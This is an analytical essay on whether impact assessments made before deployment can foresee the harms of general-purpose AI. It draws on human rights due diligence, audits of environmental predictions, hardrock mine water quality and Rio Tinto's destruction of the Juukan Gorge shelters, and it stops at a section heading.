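# Can impact assessments made before deployment anticipate the harms of general-purpose AI?

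## What impact assessments are meant to do, and how to tell whether they work

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to identify the effects of a project, product or policy on people or the environment, ideally before it begins, while those in charge can still change or stop it. Many governments have long required these assessments for dams, mines and roads. Companies and public bodies are now increasingly expected to work out whom an AI system may harm before they put it into use. How much such an assessment can anticipate depends partly on the system and partly on what counts as success.

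The procedure varies little from one field to another. MacNaughton (2015), in *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, describes six steps. Assessors first screen the proposal, often at a desk, to decide whether it needs a full study. They then set the scope by choosing the team, the people and interests to examine, and the sources of information. They collect data from official papers, experts and people likely to be affected. They compare the probable effects with a standard, put a draft and some alternatives up for debate, and end with a published decision and a plan for monitoring. MacNaughton follows John Kemm, a specialist in health impact assessment, in reserving the term "impact assessment" for studies of future effects. A study made afterwards is monitoring or evaluation, which may be valuable but comes too late to improve or abandon the original proposal.

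### From environmental law to human rights

Environmental impact assessment developed in the 1960s, and social impact assessment soon followed, often as a chapter of the same document. In 1979 the Secretary-General of the United Nations suggested that development projects might also need a "human rights impact statement", modeled on the environmental one. Lawrence Gostin and Jonathan Mann worked out a method for assessing the human rights impact of public health policies in 1994, but by MacNaughton's account the idea got serious attention only after 2000. Human rights assessors compare a proposal with legal standards, which the status quo may already fail to meet, whereas other kinds of assessment usually use the status quo as the baseline.

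Impact assessment lost some of its strengths when it was adapted from the environment to human rights. TeachBHR's teaching note *Human Rights Impact Assessment* points out that effects on rights are harder to quantify than effects on soil, air and water. Environmental and social assessments also typically come before a project, whereas the World Bank's *Human Rights Impact Assessments* (2013), a review of the literature up to that point, found that most human rights assessments had come after the event. By MacNaughton's definition, much of the early practice was therefore not impact assessment, and its record provides little evidence of whether anyone can anticipate harm.

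### The steps of due diligence

The main standard for companies is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They are not legally binding on companies, but most due diligence laws and benchmarks derive from them. Their central idea is human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, tracks and reports the harm it may do to people's rights. A human rights impact assessment is one tool within that process, a study of a single project, product or market. Götzmann, in *Human Rights Impact Assessment of Business Activities* (2017), stresses that companies may also include this work in an environmental or social assessment, provided they cover human rights fully.

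Principles 17 to 21 lay out four steps. First, the company identifies harm that it may cause or contribute to, or harm by a business partner that is linked to its products. According to the official commentary, the purpose is to understand "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". This typically means studying the local situation before the activity starts, establishing who is at risk, listing the relevant rights and projecting how the activity could harm those people. The company should consult them directly where it can. Second, it assigns responsibility and a budget for responding, and stops or changes what it is doing. If the harm comes from a partner, it uses whatever leverage it has. Third, it tracks whether the response worked, using indicators and feedback from those affected. Fourth, it communicates enough for outsiders to judge the response.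 The company repeats the cycle before entering a market or launching a product, when circumstances change, and periodically in between.

Few companies can deal with every risk at once, so they have to rank them. A conventional risk register weighs likelihood and severity together, often by multiplying them. Under Principle 24 of the Guiding Principles, a company that has to choose should instead begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. Severity covers how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. The UN human rights office states in its interpretive guide, *The corporate responsibility to respect human rights* (2011), that a low probability does not offset a high severity. A conventional register might rank a one-in-a-hundred chance that security guards will fire on protesters below a near-certain delay in overtime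 pay. The Guiding Principles put the risk of shooting first and use likelihood only to rank harms of comparable severity.

General-purpose AI makes the first step of this method difficult. The term means an AI model or system that can perform many different tasks, so its users decide what to do with it. Someone assessing a mine knows the site, the river below it, the nearest villages and roughly how many people will work there, and can consult the people affected. The developer of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that builds it, lacks equivalent information about most of the ways the model will be used. A deployer, the company or institution that puts the model to use, may build it into a tutoring service or a benefits office. One person may use it to draft a contract and another to talk through a divorce. The developer has to assess the effects on specific people in a specific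 context before either is known, and some of the people at risk will never use the system themselves. The Guiding Principles offer a partial solution. Where a company has too many suppliers or customers to examine each one, the commentary advises it to pick the general areas of greatest risk, and a developer can do the same with foreseeable uses. But the developer still has to predict which areas those are, and harms that arise outside them will not have been assessed.

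### Four questions and two kinds of error

An impact assessment can fail at several points, and each calls for a different remedy, so after a harm it is more useful to ask where the assessment failed than whether it did. Suppose a dye works poisons a well downstream. Four questions, asked in order, locate the failure. Was the harm in scope? If the study covered only the factory site, even skilled assessors would not have considered the well. Did the assessors name the harm in advance? They may have looked downstream but considered only fish. Did anyone act? The report may have recommended a filter that the finance department rejected. Did the action prevent the harm? The company may have bought a filter that was too small. Better foresight would help with the first two failures, but not when a company ignores a warning it already has.

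Assessors can also make two kinds of error. A miss is a harm that occurred but that nobody had predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. Most of the difficulty in judging assessments comes from false alarms, because identifying one requires knowing what would have happened without any action. If the dye works installs a good filter and the well stays clean, an observer sees a warning followed by no harm, just as she would if the dye had been harmless all along. She can't tell from the record whether somebody prevented a harm or the warning was a false alarm.

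Publicity makes this worse because journalists, courts and campaigners investigate disasters, so the cases with a detailed public record are mostly failures. A project that went well because of a change to a draft leaves little record, and a project that its owners dropped after an unfavourable assessment has no outcome to study. Hindsight, by contrast, can make an assessment look more accurate than it was. People who know an outcome find it more predictable than it was, and a report that lists 200 concerns will usually include one that resembles the eventual harm. A fair test has to measure how precisely the report described the harm, how high it ranked it, and how many other concerns ranked as high but never happened.

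### A hundred invented projects

An example with invented numbers shows which figures one would need. Suppose assessors study 100 projects, each of which could do one kind of serious harm, and someone checks five years later what happened.

| | Harm occurred | No harm occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors predicted harm | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Assessors predicted no harm | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

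A newspaper reader knows only the left-hand column, which shows the 16 communities that were harmed. Six had no warning and ten had a warning that did not help, so assessment looks useless. Someone with the whole table can also see that 30 of the 40 warnings were not followed by harm, which makes assessment look prone to false alarms.

Both conclusions are premature, because the table doesn't show why no harm occurred in the 30 projects where assessors predicted it. If 24 of those projects had real dangers that the companies removed, then without the assessments harm would have struck 40 projects (the 16 that it did strike and the 24 that escaped). The assessors would have foreseen harm in 34 of those 40, and their work would have led companies to prevent it in 24, or 60 per cent. If all 30 were false alarms, the table would be the same, but harm would have struck 16 projects with or without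 the assessments. The assessors would have foreseen harm in ten of those 16 and prevented none of it.

A record of what the companies did narrows the range. If they changed something in only 12 of the 30 projects, and nobody else stepped in, then the other 18 warnings were by definition false alarms, and the assessments prevented at most 12 harms. Estimating how many they did prevent requires a second group of similar projects that were not assessed. If harm occurred in 28 out of 100 of those projects, and in 16 out of 100 of the assessed ones, the best estimate is that assessment prevented 12 harms.

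Even that figure would be uncertain. With groups of this size, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 11 either way, so the true number could be anywhere from roughly one to 23. The groups also have to be alike. The comparison will understate the benefit if companies assess their most dangerous projects first, and overstate it if the companies that assess are simply the more careful ones. Choosing at random which projects to assess would remove this bias, but few regulators would do it.

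For rare harms, the samples needed are impractically large. Suppose that assessment cuts the frequency of some catastrophe from one project in 100 to one in 200. A researcher would need about 4,700 projects in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that improvement at the usual standard of statistical significance. The Guiding Principles give higher priority to grave but unlikely harms, so the method concentrates effort where its success is hardest to prove. In practice, researchers are left with the close study of single cases. A well-documented case can establish that assessors missed a harm or that managers ignored a warning, but it can seldom establish with the same confidence that an assessment prevented a harm.

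### What evaluations have found

Researchers have barely begun to collect figures of this kind. Götzmann wrote in 2017 that she knew of no empirical study that systematically evaluated how effective human rights impact assessments of business activities are at the project or site level. No such study seems to have appeared by late 2026, though the field is so scattered that one could have gone unnoticed. Effectiveness is hard to measure partly because the label covers very different things. Götzmann found it applied to anything from a short desk review to a months-long investigation involving many groups of people, and an average effect across that range would not mean much. It is also hard to tie a particular outcome to a particular project, which the World Bank review lists among the method's standing challenges.

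Follow-up would help, and guidance already recommends it. A summary by GSDRC, a British research service on governance and development, includes a monitoring and review procedure to show whether anyone carried out the recommendations and whether the effects matched the predictions. Both findings are close to the figures missing from the table above.

Most of the research since 2017 concerns due diligence as a whole, particularly the laws that require it. Modern Slavery PEC's *Effectiveness of mandatory human rights and environmental due diligence* (2024), an evidence review by a British research centre, distinguishes three meanings of "effective" for such a law: companies comply with it, companies change how they behave, or abuses decline. Some figures exist on compliance. The German government said in 2016 that it would not legislate if half of all companies with more than 500 employees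 had adequate due diligence by 2020. Its 2020 survey put the share at 13 to 17 per cent. The reviewers found very little empirical evidence in English on whether abuses decline. They suggest this is because the laws are recent, few have invested in monitoring them, and outcomes are hard to measure.

Dupont, Pietrzak and Verbrugge (2024), in *A step in the right direction, or more of the same?*, systematically reviewed the research on these laws and reached a similar conclusion. Companies report better than they did, but to meet their duties they often rely on supplier audits and codes of conduct, which may not address the underlying problems. Researchers sometimes choose not to evaluate outcomes. When three organisations in the field collected examples of due diligence by banks and investors, they stated on the first page that they had not evaluated the human rights outcomes. *The World Still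 Awaits a Proper Evaluation of Human Rights Due Diligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises this omission.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from France. Since 2017, French law has required companies above a certain size to publish and carry out a due diligence plan, but smaller ones are exempt. In *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law*, Gerner-Beuerle, Gomtsian and Schuster (2026) used that threshold to study 141 listed companies from 2010 to 2023. They compared the companies' ESG scores, which are ratings of environmental, social and governance performance that agencies sell to investors. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in score among exempt companies from the change among companies under the law over the same years. For example, if companies under the law had gained five points and exempt companies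 12, the estimate would be minus seven.

The estimate was negative, with overall scores 12 to 16 per cent lower for companies under the law. The gap appeared in the social and environmental scores but not in governance, which the law does not cover. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a second agency's ratings for 120 of the companies, the overall and social scores were again lower, but the environmental scores did not differ significantly.

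The lower scores do not show that the law made companies behave worse. Gerner-Beuerle and colleagues suggest that companies may have stopped tailoring their policies to the agencies' checklists, or may have disclosed their problems more honestly. In either case, scores could fall while conduct stayed the same or even improved. A less favourable possibility is that companies changed only their paperwork while the law drew attention to their lack of progress. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The study also relies on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. The researchers report that the groups had not been moving in parallel, although they try to correct for this. Their closest measure of actual harm is a score based on the number of controversies in the news. They found no significant link between the law and this score, but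 the whole sample had only about eight controversies a year, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

*Civil liability for lead firms in GVCs* (Lafarre and Rombouts, 2026) studied the same law with the same method and ratings from the same main agency, but found the opposite result. Human rights scores improved after the law, especially among companies that had started with low scores. Lafarre and Rombouts also doubt that the scores measure harm, and think the improvement more likely reflects better procedures, disclosure and internal risk management than a substantive reduction in harm. Since the ratings could rise or fall without any change for the people at risk, they cannot show whether the law prevents harm. Company accounts cannot show this either. Reinsberg and Steinert (2025) studied 11,504 French firms and found that the law had no significant effect on the likelihood of profit,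 which weakens the complaint that due diligence is ruinous but does not show what due diligence achieves.

To learn whether assessors can at least predict impacts, we have to look at environmental assessment, an older practice. Environmental assessors make many of their forecasts about noise, dust and water, in units that someone can measure later.

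## Environmental impact predictions checked against what happened

To audit an environmental assessment, a researcher compares what the assessors predicted with what happened. *Introduction to Environmental Impact Assessment* (Glasson, Therivel and Chadwick, 1999) lists this as the final step of an assessment and the one that lets assessors learn from their mistakes. At the time, British law did not require the monitoring that such an audit depends on.

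The auditor starts with the environmental statement, the published report of the assessment, and lists every prediction in it. Suppose the statement for a quarry predicts that blasting will be no louder than 115 decibels at the nearest farmhouse, that dust will have "no significant effect" on a wood, and that grassland will cover the site again within 30 years of closure. The auditor has to discard the dust prediction because nobody defined "significant". It is too early to test the grassland prediction. To test the blasting prediction, she needs noise records from the farmhouse, so she has to discard it too if the company measured noise only at the quarry gate. If she has those records, she must still decide how closely they must match the prediction for it to count as accurate, and check that the noise came from the quarry rather than a nearby road.

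*Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, covers whether predictions were accurate, whether developers kept to the conditions regulators had set, and whether the assessment procedure as a whole worked. Checking the conditions helps an auditor learn whether anyone acted, which the accuracy of the predictions cannot show.

### Two national audits

Australian assessors produced up to 1,000 environmental statements between 1974 and 1982. In *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, Buckley (1991) found monitoring data good enough to test the predictions for only 3 per cent of them, mostly those for large and often controversial projects.

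He expressed accuracy as a ratio, so a forecast of 30 units of pollution scores 50 per cent if the true figure is 60. For predictions that were testable, quantified and important to the decision, accuracy averaged 44 per cent, with a standard error of five points. The average was 33 per cent where the impact proved worse than predicted, which corresponds roughly to an impact three times the forecast, and 53 per cent where it was as predicted or milder. The forecasts were less accurate where errors did more damage, though part of the gap arises because any prediction that was exactly right falls into the second group.

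The average in Buckley's results measures how far off the predictions were. *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (Canadian Consulting Engineer, 2000) mistakes it for the share of predictions that came true when it likens the results to flipping a coin. A prediction that is off by a factor of two may still help an engineer choose between a small filter and a very large one, but a few of the Australian predictions were off by a factor of more than 100.

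British assessors did better in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), which covers 28 projects. The auditors visited sites, interviewed people and searched documents to check 865 predictions. They could test 488 of these, and judged 383 (79 per cent) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. Of all 865 predictions, they judged about 44 per cent accurate or nearly accurate and 12 per cent inaccurate, and could not test the other 44 per cent.

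The auditors found only six impacts that the assessors had not predicted, or about one for every five projects. Other evidence suggests that environmental assessors are fairly good at identifying harms. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional institute for Australia and New Zealand, describes completely missed impacts as rare but errors in predicting an impact's size as common. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a more recent review of assessment reports for very large Indian projects in four sectors, likewise treats identifying impacts as the least troublesome stage of prediction. The count of six is probably too low, because some effects take decades to appear and auditors are more likely to find impacts that the assessment already lists. However, the true number would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion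 that assessors are fairly good at identifying harms.

The rate of 79 per cent also counts every prediction equally. With about 31 predictions per project, a project could score well even if assessors were wrong about its effect on a river, as long as they were right about things like traffic, noise and jobs.

### Water quality at American mines

*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) focused on a single outcome, whether water at American mines stayed within legal standards. The researchers identified 183 major mines for gold, silver, copper and other metals that had operated since 1975. Environmental law required some form of assessment at 137 of these mines. After about 16 months of letters, calls and library searches, the researchers had documents for 71 mines, and they compared predictions with monitoring data at 25.

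In nearly all the documents, assessors predicted that the water would meet the standards once measures to prevent or reduce harm, such as a liner under a waste heap, were in place. Mining caused surface water or groundwater to break a standard at 19 of the 25 mines (76 per cent). The pollutants included heavy metals such as copper, lead or mercury at 12 of these mines, and cyanide at ten. Assessors correctly predicted the water quality problems with these measures in place only for the McLaughlin mine in California, and even there they underestimated acid drainage, the acidic, often metal-laden water that forms when air and rain reach sulphide minerals in broken rock.

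With a few exceptions, a regulator could not approve a mine if the assessment predicted that it would break water quality standards. Almost every approved mine was therefore predicted to meet them, so the predictions could not help anyone tell a dangerous mine from a safe one. Mining companies also choose and pay the consultants who make the forecasts. Septoff (2006), in *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines*, reports that consultants who predict poor water quality often do not get hired again, though he gives no figures.

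The assessors' estimates of what would happen without mitigation were closer to the truth.

| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines where mining broke a standard | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Of these, mines with a forecast of low impact before mitigation | 4 of 15 | 2 of 13 |
| Of these, mines with a forecast of low impact after mitigation | 11 of 15 | 10 of 13 |

These figures cover only the mines where problems occurred, so they don't show whether the estimates before mitigation could separate good sites from bad ones. The study's data on individual mines allow a rough check. Eighteen mines have both surface water data and a rating of the danger before mitigation. If each mine is assigned the highest rating it received in any assessment, nine of the 12 rated moderate or high broke a surface water standard, compared with three of the six rated low. The mines rated more dangerous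 did break standards more often, but the sample is far too small to rely on, and some of the ratings come from later assessments, when problems had already appeared.

A mine's distance from surface water and its rock's potential to release acid or contaminants were more informative. Of the 13 mines that were close to surface water and had rock with moderate or high potential, 11 broke a surface water standard, compared with four of the other 12. Kuipers and colleagues found this pattern after the outcomes were known, and they warn that their samples are too small for valid statistical comparisons. Still, a regulator could have applied a rule based on these two facts before approving a mine.

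The forecasts failed for several reasons, sometimes more than one at the same mine. At 11 of the 25 mines, the assessors had misjudged the chemistry of the rock. Some assessors tested samples that did not represent what the company later dug up, and others assumed the mine would stay within rock that had already weathered, or did not wait for the results of long-term tests. At six mines, they had misjudged how water would move, for instance by overestimating how far a stream would dilute the pollution. Mitigation failed at 16 mines. Nine of these had leaking liners, failed embankments or spills of tailings, the finely ground waste left after processing. No company had studied in the field or laboratory how much its mitigation would improve the water.

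A correct warning did not prevent contamination at Twin Creeks, a gold mine in Nevada. Tests for a 1996 assessment showed that seepage from the tailings could contaminate groundwater. The company planned liners, drains and pumps, and the assessors predicted that no tailings water would escape. But cyanide had already appeared in a monitoring well in October 1995, apparently because the pool on a tailings pond had become too deep for the drains. In 2003, water from new wells in the ground beneath the pond exceeded the standards for cyanide, arsenic and mercury.

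The figure of 76 per cent may be too high for mines in general, because polluting mines generate more data and the researchers chose cases partly by how easily they could get the data, although they tried to include mines without notable problems. Shallow groundwater was also more common among the 25 mines than among the 71. Septoff nevertheless extrapolates the result to about three-quarters of all major American mines in operation. Writing for Earthworks, the campaign group that published the study, he also changes "nearly all" of the predictions to "100 percent". The 76 per cent figure does not measure damage, since breaking a standard can mean anything from a brief, slight excess to lasting contamination. However, acid drainage can take decades to develop, and some of the six remaining mines may yet cause it.

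### What a testable prediction needs

The British auditors could not test 377 predictions, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or the impact was not yet due. Ecological predictions seem especially hard to test. According to *The ecological component of EIA*, a review of British environmental statements, 93 per cent of the statements reported potential ecological impacts but only 9 per cent tried to quantify them. None contained a commitment to monitor what happened.

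Vagueness can protect the person who writes a prediction, because nobody can show that a "minor" effect turned out larger than predicted. EIANZ suggests that practitioners leave out uncertainty partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge. Few clients also pay to have predictions checked afterwards. Ann Joyner, a planner, told Canadian Consulting Engineer that consultants use formulas to decide how far a waste site should be from homes, but seldom go back to ask whether the residents were affected as predicted. Monitoring is better where a permit requires it, and Paul McDonald, who works in the same field, credits the resulting data with improvements in water treatment projects.

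*Precision of Impact Identification in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Reports* (Said, 2002) sets out what a proper prediction should contain, including a magnitude with its unit, a geographic extent, a time frame and a probability. "The mine may affect water quality" has none of these. A testable version would be "There is a 20 per cent chance that sulphate at the bridge below the mine will exceed 250 milligrams per litre in any month of the first five years." An auditor would then know what to measure, where and until when. The prediction should also specify the design it assumes, because otherwise a later change to the drains could be used to excuse a wrong prediction.

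Assessors can often get an initial estimate by measuring similar developments. *Environmental impact assessment* (1991) describes a case in which a developer proposed a new marina and researchers compared organisms at existing marinas in the area with those at natural sites there.

A single outcome cannot refute a probability, since events with a 20 per cent chance sometimes happen. The auditor needs many forecasts and a way to score them. One common method, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Of the 25 American mines, 19 broke a water standard. If the assessors had given each mine a 5 per cent chance of doing so, their score would have been about 0.69. Someone with no knowledge of mining who answered "50 per cent"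 every time would have scored 0.25.

### Can an assessment help if its forecasts are poor?

Defenders of the practice reply that its purpose is to improve projects, and that forecasting is only a means to that end. Glasson and colleagues note that a statement showing serious, unavoidable harm could contribute to a decision to change a project substantially or abandon it. A successful warning may then look like a false alarm, as with the filter at the dye works. Some of the Australian forecasts that proved too pessimistic may have been warnings of this kind.

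The mine study offers some support. Assessors had rated the danger to groundwater before mitigation as moderate or high at 11 of the 13 mines that later polluted it, and the companies planned liners, treatment plants and other measures. Those measures may have reduced the pollution even where they didn't keep it within the standards. Companies also withdrew a handful of proposals after the assessment process. Kuipers and colleagues do not give the reasons, and the price of copper could explain the withdrawals as easily as the assessments could.

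The Flambeau mine in Wisconsin may be the defenders' best example. Its 1990 assessment badly underestimated the metals in the water that would collect in the refilled pit. Manganese reached 37 milligrams per litre against a prediction of 0.725, and iron reached 12 against 0.32. But the plan also included lined stockpiles, water treatment before discharge and lime in the refilled pit, and monitoring between 2000 and 2003 showed no observable change in the river. This is weak evidence that the river stayed clean, because the downstream sampling point was above the place where water from part of the site entered the river, and groundwater between the pit and the river exceeded drinking water standards.

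The defence is plausible, but it rests mostly on evidence that companies changed their plans. It is much less clear whether the changes reduced harm, because none of these audits includes comparable projects that went ahead without an assessment. Redesign also cannot fully make up for poor forecasting, because engineers need forecasts to design the remedy. At the Zortman and Landusky mine in Montana, assessors underestimated the size of storms, and drains sized for smaller storms are likely to overflow.

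### What the auditors had to work with

Environmental auditors have advantages that people assessing a general-purpose AI system at release mostly lack. A mine has a fixed site, so an auditor knows which stream to sample and can look for measurements taken before the digging began.

The activity at a mine is also known. If the company plans to extract gold with cyanide, the assessors can tell the laboratory to test for cyanide. Mines change as they grow, so Kuipers and colleagues advise assessors to keep updating their predictions, but the activity is still mining. A general-purpose model has neither a fixed site nor a known activity, so an auditor cannot tell in advance where to look or what to measure.

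Only some of the outcomes of AI can be measured. A developer can count a model's errors on a set of test questions, much as a laboratory can measure sulphate. But there is no agreed unit for the harm that bad advice does to a marriage, and often no record of how the marriage was going before. Developers may have detailed usage logs, which is more than many mine regulators have, but the logs contain what people typed and seldom what happened to them afterwards. Researchers can compare lists of AI risks with recorded incidents, but without quantities, places or dates they can test little more than whether someone had named the harm.

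A deployer with one defined use is in a better position to make predictions that can be checked. A benefits office that wants a model to screen applications knows who will apply, what the model will do and how often its staff wrongly refuse people now. It can predict the rate of wrongful refusals for the first year, with a probability attached, and then check the prediction against a random sample of decisions.

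## The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark and the destruction of Juukan Gorge

An investor who wants to know whether a mining group respects human rights has no single forecast or set of decisions to check, because the group may run dozens of sites and buy from thousands of suppliers. Some investors therefore rely on scores. The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark has scored large companies since 2017 on how well they follow the UN Guiding Principles. By 2023 it covered 244 companies in five industries: food and farming, clothing, extraction (mainly mining, oil and gas), electronics and cars. In May 2020 Rio Tinto, then the highest-ranked mining company, blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge, one of the most important archaeological sites in Australia.

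### How the benchmark scores a company

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation, publishes the benchmark. Its researchers work from a desk, comparing what a company has made public with a list of indicators, most of which derive from the Guiding Principles. They then send the company a draft scorecard, which it can question by email or in a call, and it can submit further evidence before they settle the final version. The Alliance's *The state of play on business and human rights* (2024) groups the indicators into seven areas: policy commitments, board oversight, human rights in everyday management, due diligence, complaints and remedy, industry-specific practices, and responses to serious allegations.

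This method applies the same standard to every company, and outsiders can look up the evidence. Some indicators also require more than a promise, such as an account of what the company did about a particular risk. But that account comes mostly from the company. If two clothing brands both pay their suppliers late, the one that publishes a policy on prompt payment may well score higher.

A score can also rise because a company has learned to document what it already does. Of the companies that improved fastest, 90 per cent had answered the researchers' queries at least twice. The alliance takes this as a sign that engagement speeds up progress, but companies that answer queries could also be providing more evidence of existing practices.

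### Identifying risks and acting on them

To measure change between 2018 and 2023, the researchers compared each company's first assessment with its latest, using 96 requirements that had stayed much the same. Scores rose at 64 per cent of companies, though by no more than ten percentage points at about half of these. Companies did best on written commitments, meeting 38 per cent of the requirements on average. They met an average of 15 per cent of the requirements for industry-specific practices to prevent harm.

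The same gap appears within due diligence. By their latest assessment, 42 per cent of companies identified risks in their own operations, up from 30 per cent, and 45 per cent did so in their supply chains. But the share that worked out which risks were most serious stayed at 32 per cent. Only 18 per cent showed how they acted on the most serious risks in their operations, up from 16 per cent at the start, and the figure for supply chains stayed at 16 per cent.

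If these figures reflect what companies did, many fail on the third of the four questions, which is whether anyone acted. But the figures may not reflect conduct very closely, because some of the other 82 per cent may have acted without publishing anything about it, and some of the 18 per cent may have described measures that achieved little.

Among companies based in countries with mandatory due diligence laws, 29 per cent showed action on supply chain risks, up 11 points from their first assessment. The share elsewhere slipped to 14 per cent. The alliance credits the laws, and it may be right, since a legal duty gives managers a reason to act, but the comparison is too weak to establish this.

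One problem is the small number of companies. If 29 per cent of one group and 14 per cent of the other average out at 16 per cent overall, the first group contains only about one company in eight, or roughly 30 of the 244. On that estimate, the 11-point rise comes from three or four companies. The benchmark also has no score for French companies from before France's 2017 law, because the comparison starts in 2018.

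Countries with such laws differ from others in ways that could matter as much as the laws, such as the strength of their unions or the interests of their investors. Japanese companies more than doubled their implementation of due diligence over the period, which the alliance attributes to government guidelines rather than a statute. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *80% of companies fail on human rights due diligence* reports that, among the 2,000 companies in its broader Social Benchmark, those in countries with human rights regulations score nearly 60 per cent higher on average than those elsewhere. The gap between high-impact industries and others is larger, at over 80 per cent, and the alliance thinks closer public scrutiny and better guidance are the likely reasons for it.

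Like the ESG ratings of French companies, these scores can rise without any change for the people at risk, because the researchers looked for published evidence of action and did not measure its results.

### What Rio Tinto knew about the gorge

On 24 May 2020 Rio Tinto set off a blast to extend Brockman 4, an iron ore mine in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The blast wrecked the Juukan 2 rock shelter, which held evidence of human occupation going back 46,000 years, and damaged a second shelter, Juukan 1. The traditional owners of the land are the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples. Juukan was the grandfather of some of their present leaders.

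Researchers had studied the shelters repeatedly before Rio Tinto destroyed them. The company had dealt with the PKKP since 2003, and it commissioned archaeological and ethnographic surveys of the area in 2008. Heather Builth, who later became the PKKP's heritage manager, reported on the gorge's cultural significance in July and September 2013. Archaeologists excavated the shelters in 2014 and recovered about 7,000 artefacts, including a grinding stone about 30,000 years old and part of a 4,000-year-old belt of human hair, which geneticists matched to the PKKP. According to the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia's *Never Again* (2020), the interim report of a parliamentary inquiry, an archaeological report funded by Rio Tinto described Juukan 2 as having "the highest archaeological significance in Australia". The company had also paid for a documentary about the shelters.

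The harm was therefore in scope, and the company had identified it. Under section 18 of Western Australia's Aboriginal Heritage Act, a minister can allow someone to damage a site that the Act otherwise protects. In its draft application in October 2013, Rio Tinto stated that expanding the pit would "fully impact" both shelters. The minister consented in December.

Wahlquist and Allam (2020) reported in *Rio Tinto blew up Juukan Gorge rock shelters* that the company had considered four designs for the pit, according to its submission to the inquiry. Three would have spared the shelters, but the company chose the fourth to reach more high-grade ore. It did not show the PKKP the four designs at a meeting in March 2013, and the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia (2021) concluded in its final report that showing them the designs might have saved the shelters.

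### Where the information stopped

Rio Tinto sent the draft application for consent to a regional Aboriginal body instead of the PKKP's own corporation, and could find no record of a reply. When the PKKP eventually obtained the document, they found "N/A" in the space for the sites' ethnographic significance. The document also left out an archaeologist's recommendation about preserving Juukan 2. The state committee that examined the application did not catch the errors.

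Rio Tinto says the PKKP knew, or should have known, what it intended, citing a July 2013 presentation and other discussions. The PKKP reply that mining companies often seek such consents as a precaution against accidental damage, and that a map they had been given showed the gorge outside the pit. Both accounts could be sincere. Sending a copy of the draft to the right address would probably have settled the matter.

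The 2014 excavation showed archaeologists that Juukan 2 was exceptional, but it also completed the work that Rio Tinto had agreed to do before mining. The company removed the shelters from the system that flagged heritage sites to its mine planners. Chris Salisbury, who ran the iron ore business, told the inquiry that as a result nothing alerted the people who planned the drilling and the loading of explosives. In *Governance engagement*, an address to investors as the company's chairman, Thompson (2020) said that the danger was also missing from the mine's risk register and called it a "sleeping risk". State law made matters worse because it offered no way to reopen a consent when new evidence appeared.

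So the archaeologists and the heritage staff who dealt with them knew, but the mine's planners apparently did not. It is less clear what senior managers knew. Thompson said that archaeological reports in 2014 and 2018 had stated the site's national significance. He asked why nobody had raised this with senior management or, if somebody had, why managers ignored it, but he had no simple answer.

Two witnesses with long experience of Rio Tinto's community work blamed a reorganisation that began in 2016. Glynn Cochrane had helped set up the old system, in which mine managers were responsible for relations with local people and took advice from specialists. He and Bruce Harvey told the inquiry that the company had handed this work to people from public relations. Harvey argued that the change led directly to the destruction. His claim seems too strong, since the company had chosen the pit design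 by 2013 and cleared the shelters for mining in 2014. But the reorganisation helps explain why nobody corrected the mistake in the following years, and the company's board also found that managers had lost knowledge of the site through staff turnover.

Warnings from the PKKP did not save the shelters either. Builth testified that in October 2019 a mine manager assured her the shelters were in no danger, but Rio Tinto denies her account. In early 2020 a further survey indicated how strongly the PKKP felt about the gorge, but nobody senior assessed it urgently. On 13 May the company loaded explosives into 226 of the 382 blast holes without telling the PKKP, who raised their concerns two days later. The technical team then postponed the blast but did not stop the loading, because it assumed every hole was already full. Workers filled most of the remaining holes over the next few days.

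According to the PKKP, Rio Tinto removed seven charges before the blast to protect three other heritage sites for which it had no legal consent. The PKKP had thought the work was meant to protect the shelters. If their account is right, the company could still respond to a heritage problem at a late stage, but it responded to the missing permit rather than the importance of the place. Rio Tinto says the explosives loaded by 13 May would have destroyed the shelters anyway.

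### A failure of information or a choice?

In its summary of the board's review, Rio Tinto attributed the destruction to a series of decisions and omissions over many years, with no single root cause. The parliamentary committee called the choice of pit design deliberate, blamed a culture that put commercial gain first, and judged that the board had not fully faced up to the company's deficiencies.

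Much of this disagreement concerns different years. In 2013 the company knew that the shelters mattered and that it could avoid them, but it chose to mine the ore. Better communication between departments would not have changed that decision unless someone with authority had been willing to give up the ore. After 2014 the problem was largely one of information, as the board described. The planners in 2020 seem not to have understood the consequences of the decision they were carrying out.

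The company's defence is partly valid, because the most striking evidence about Juukan 2 came from the excavation, after the minister had consented. Even an honest application in 2013 would have understated the site's significance. But the company then had six years to change the design. Its own standards required it to review risks regularly, and it had stopped reviewing them at this site because it had the permits.

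The PKKP could do little to force a review. Their agreements with Rio Tinto contained "gag clauses", which barred them from criticising its operations and from seeking legal protection for heritage sites without its consent. An assessment that relies on affected people to warn of harm will not work well if they have signed agreements that prevent them from doing so.

### The ranking after the blast

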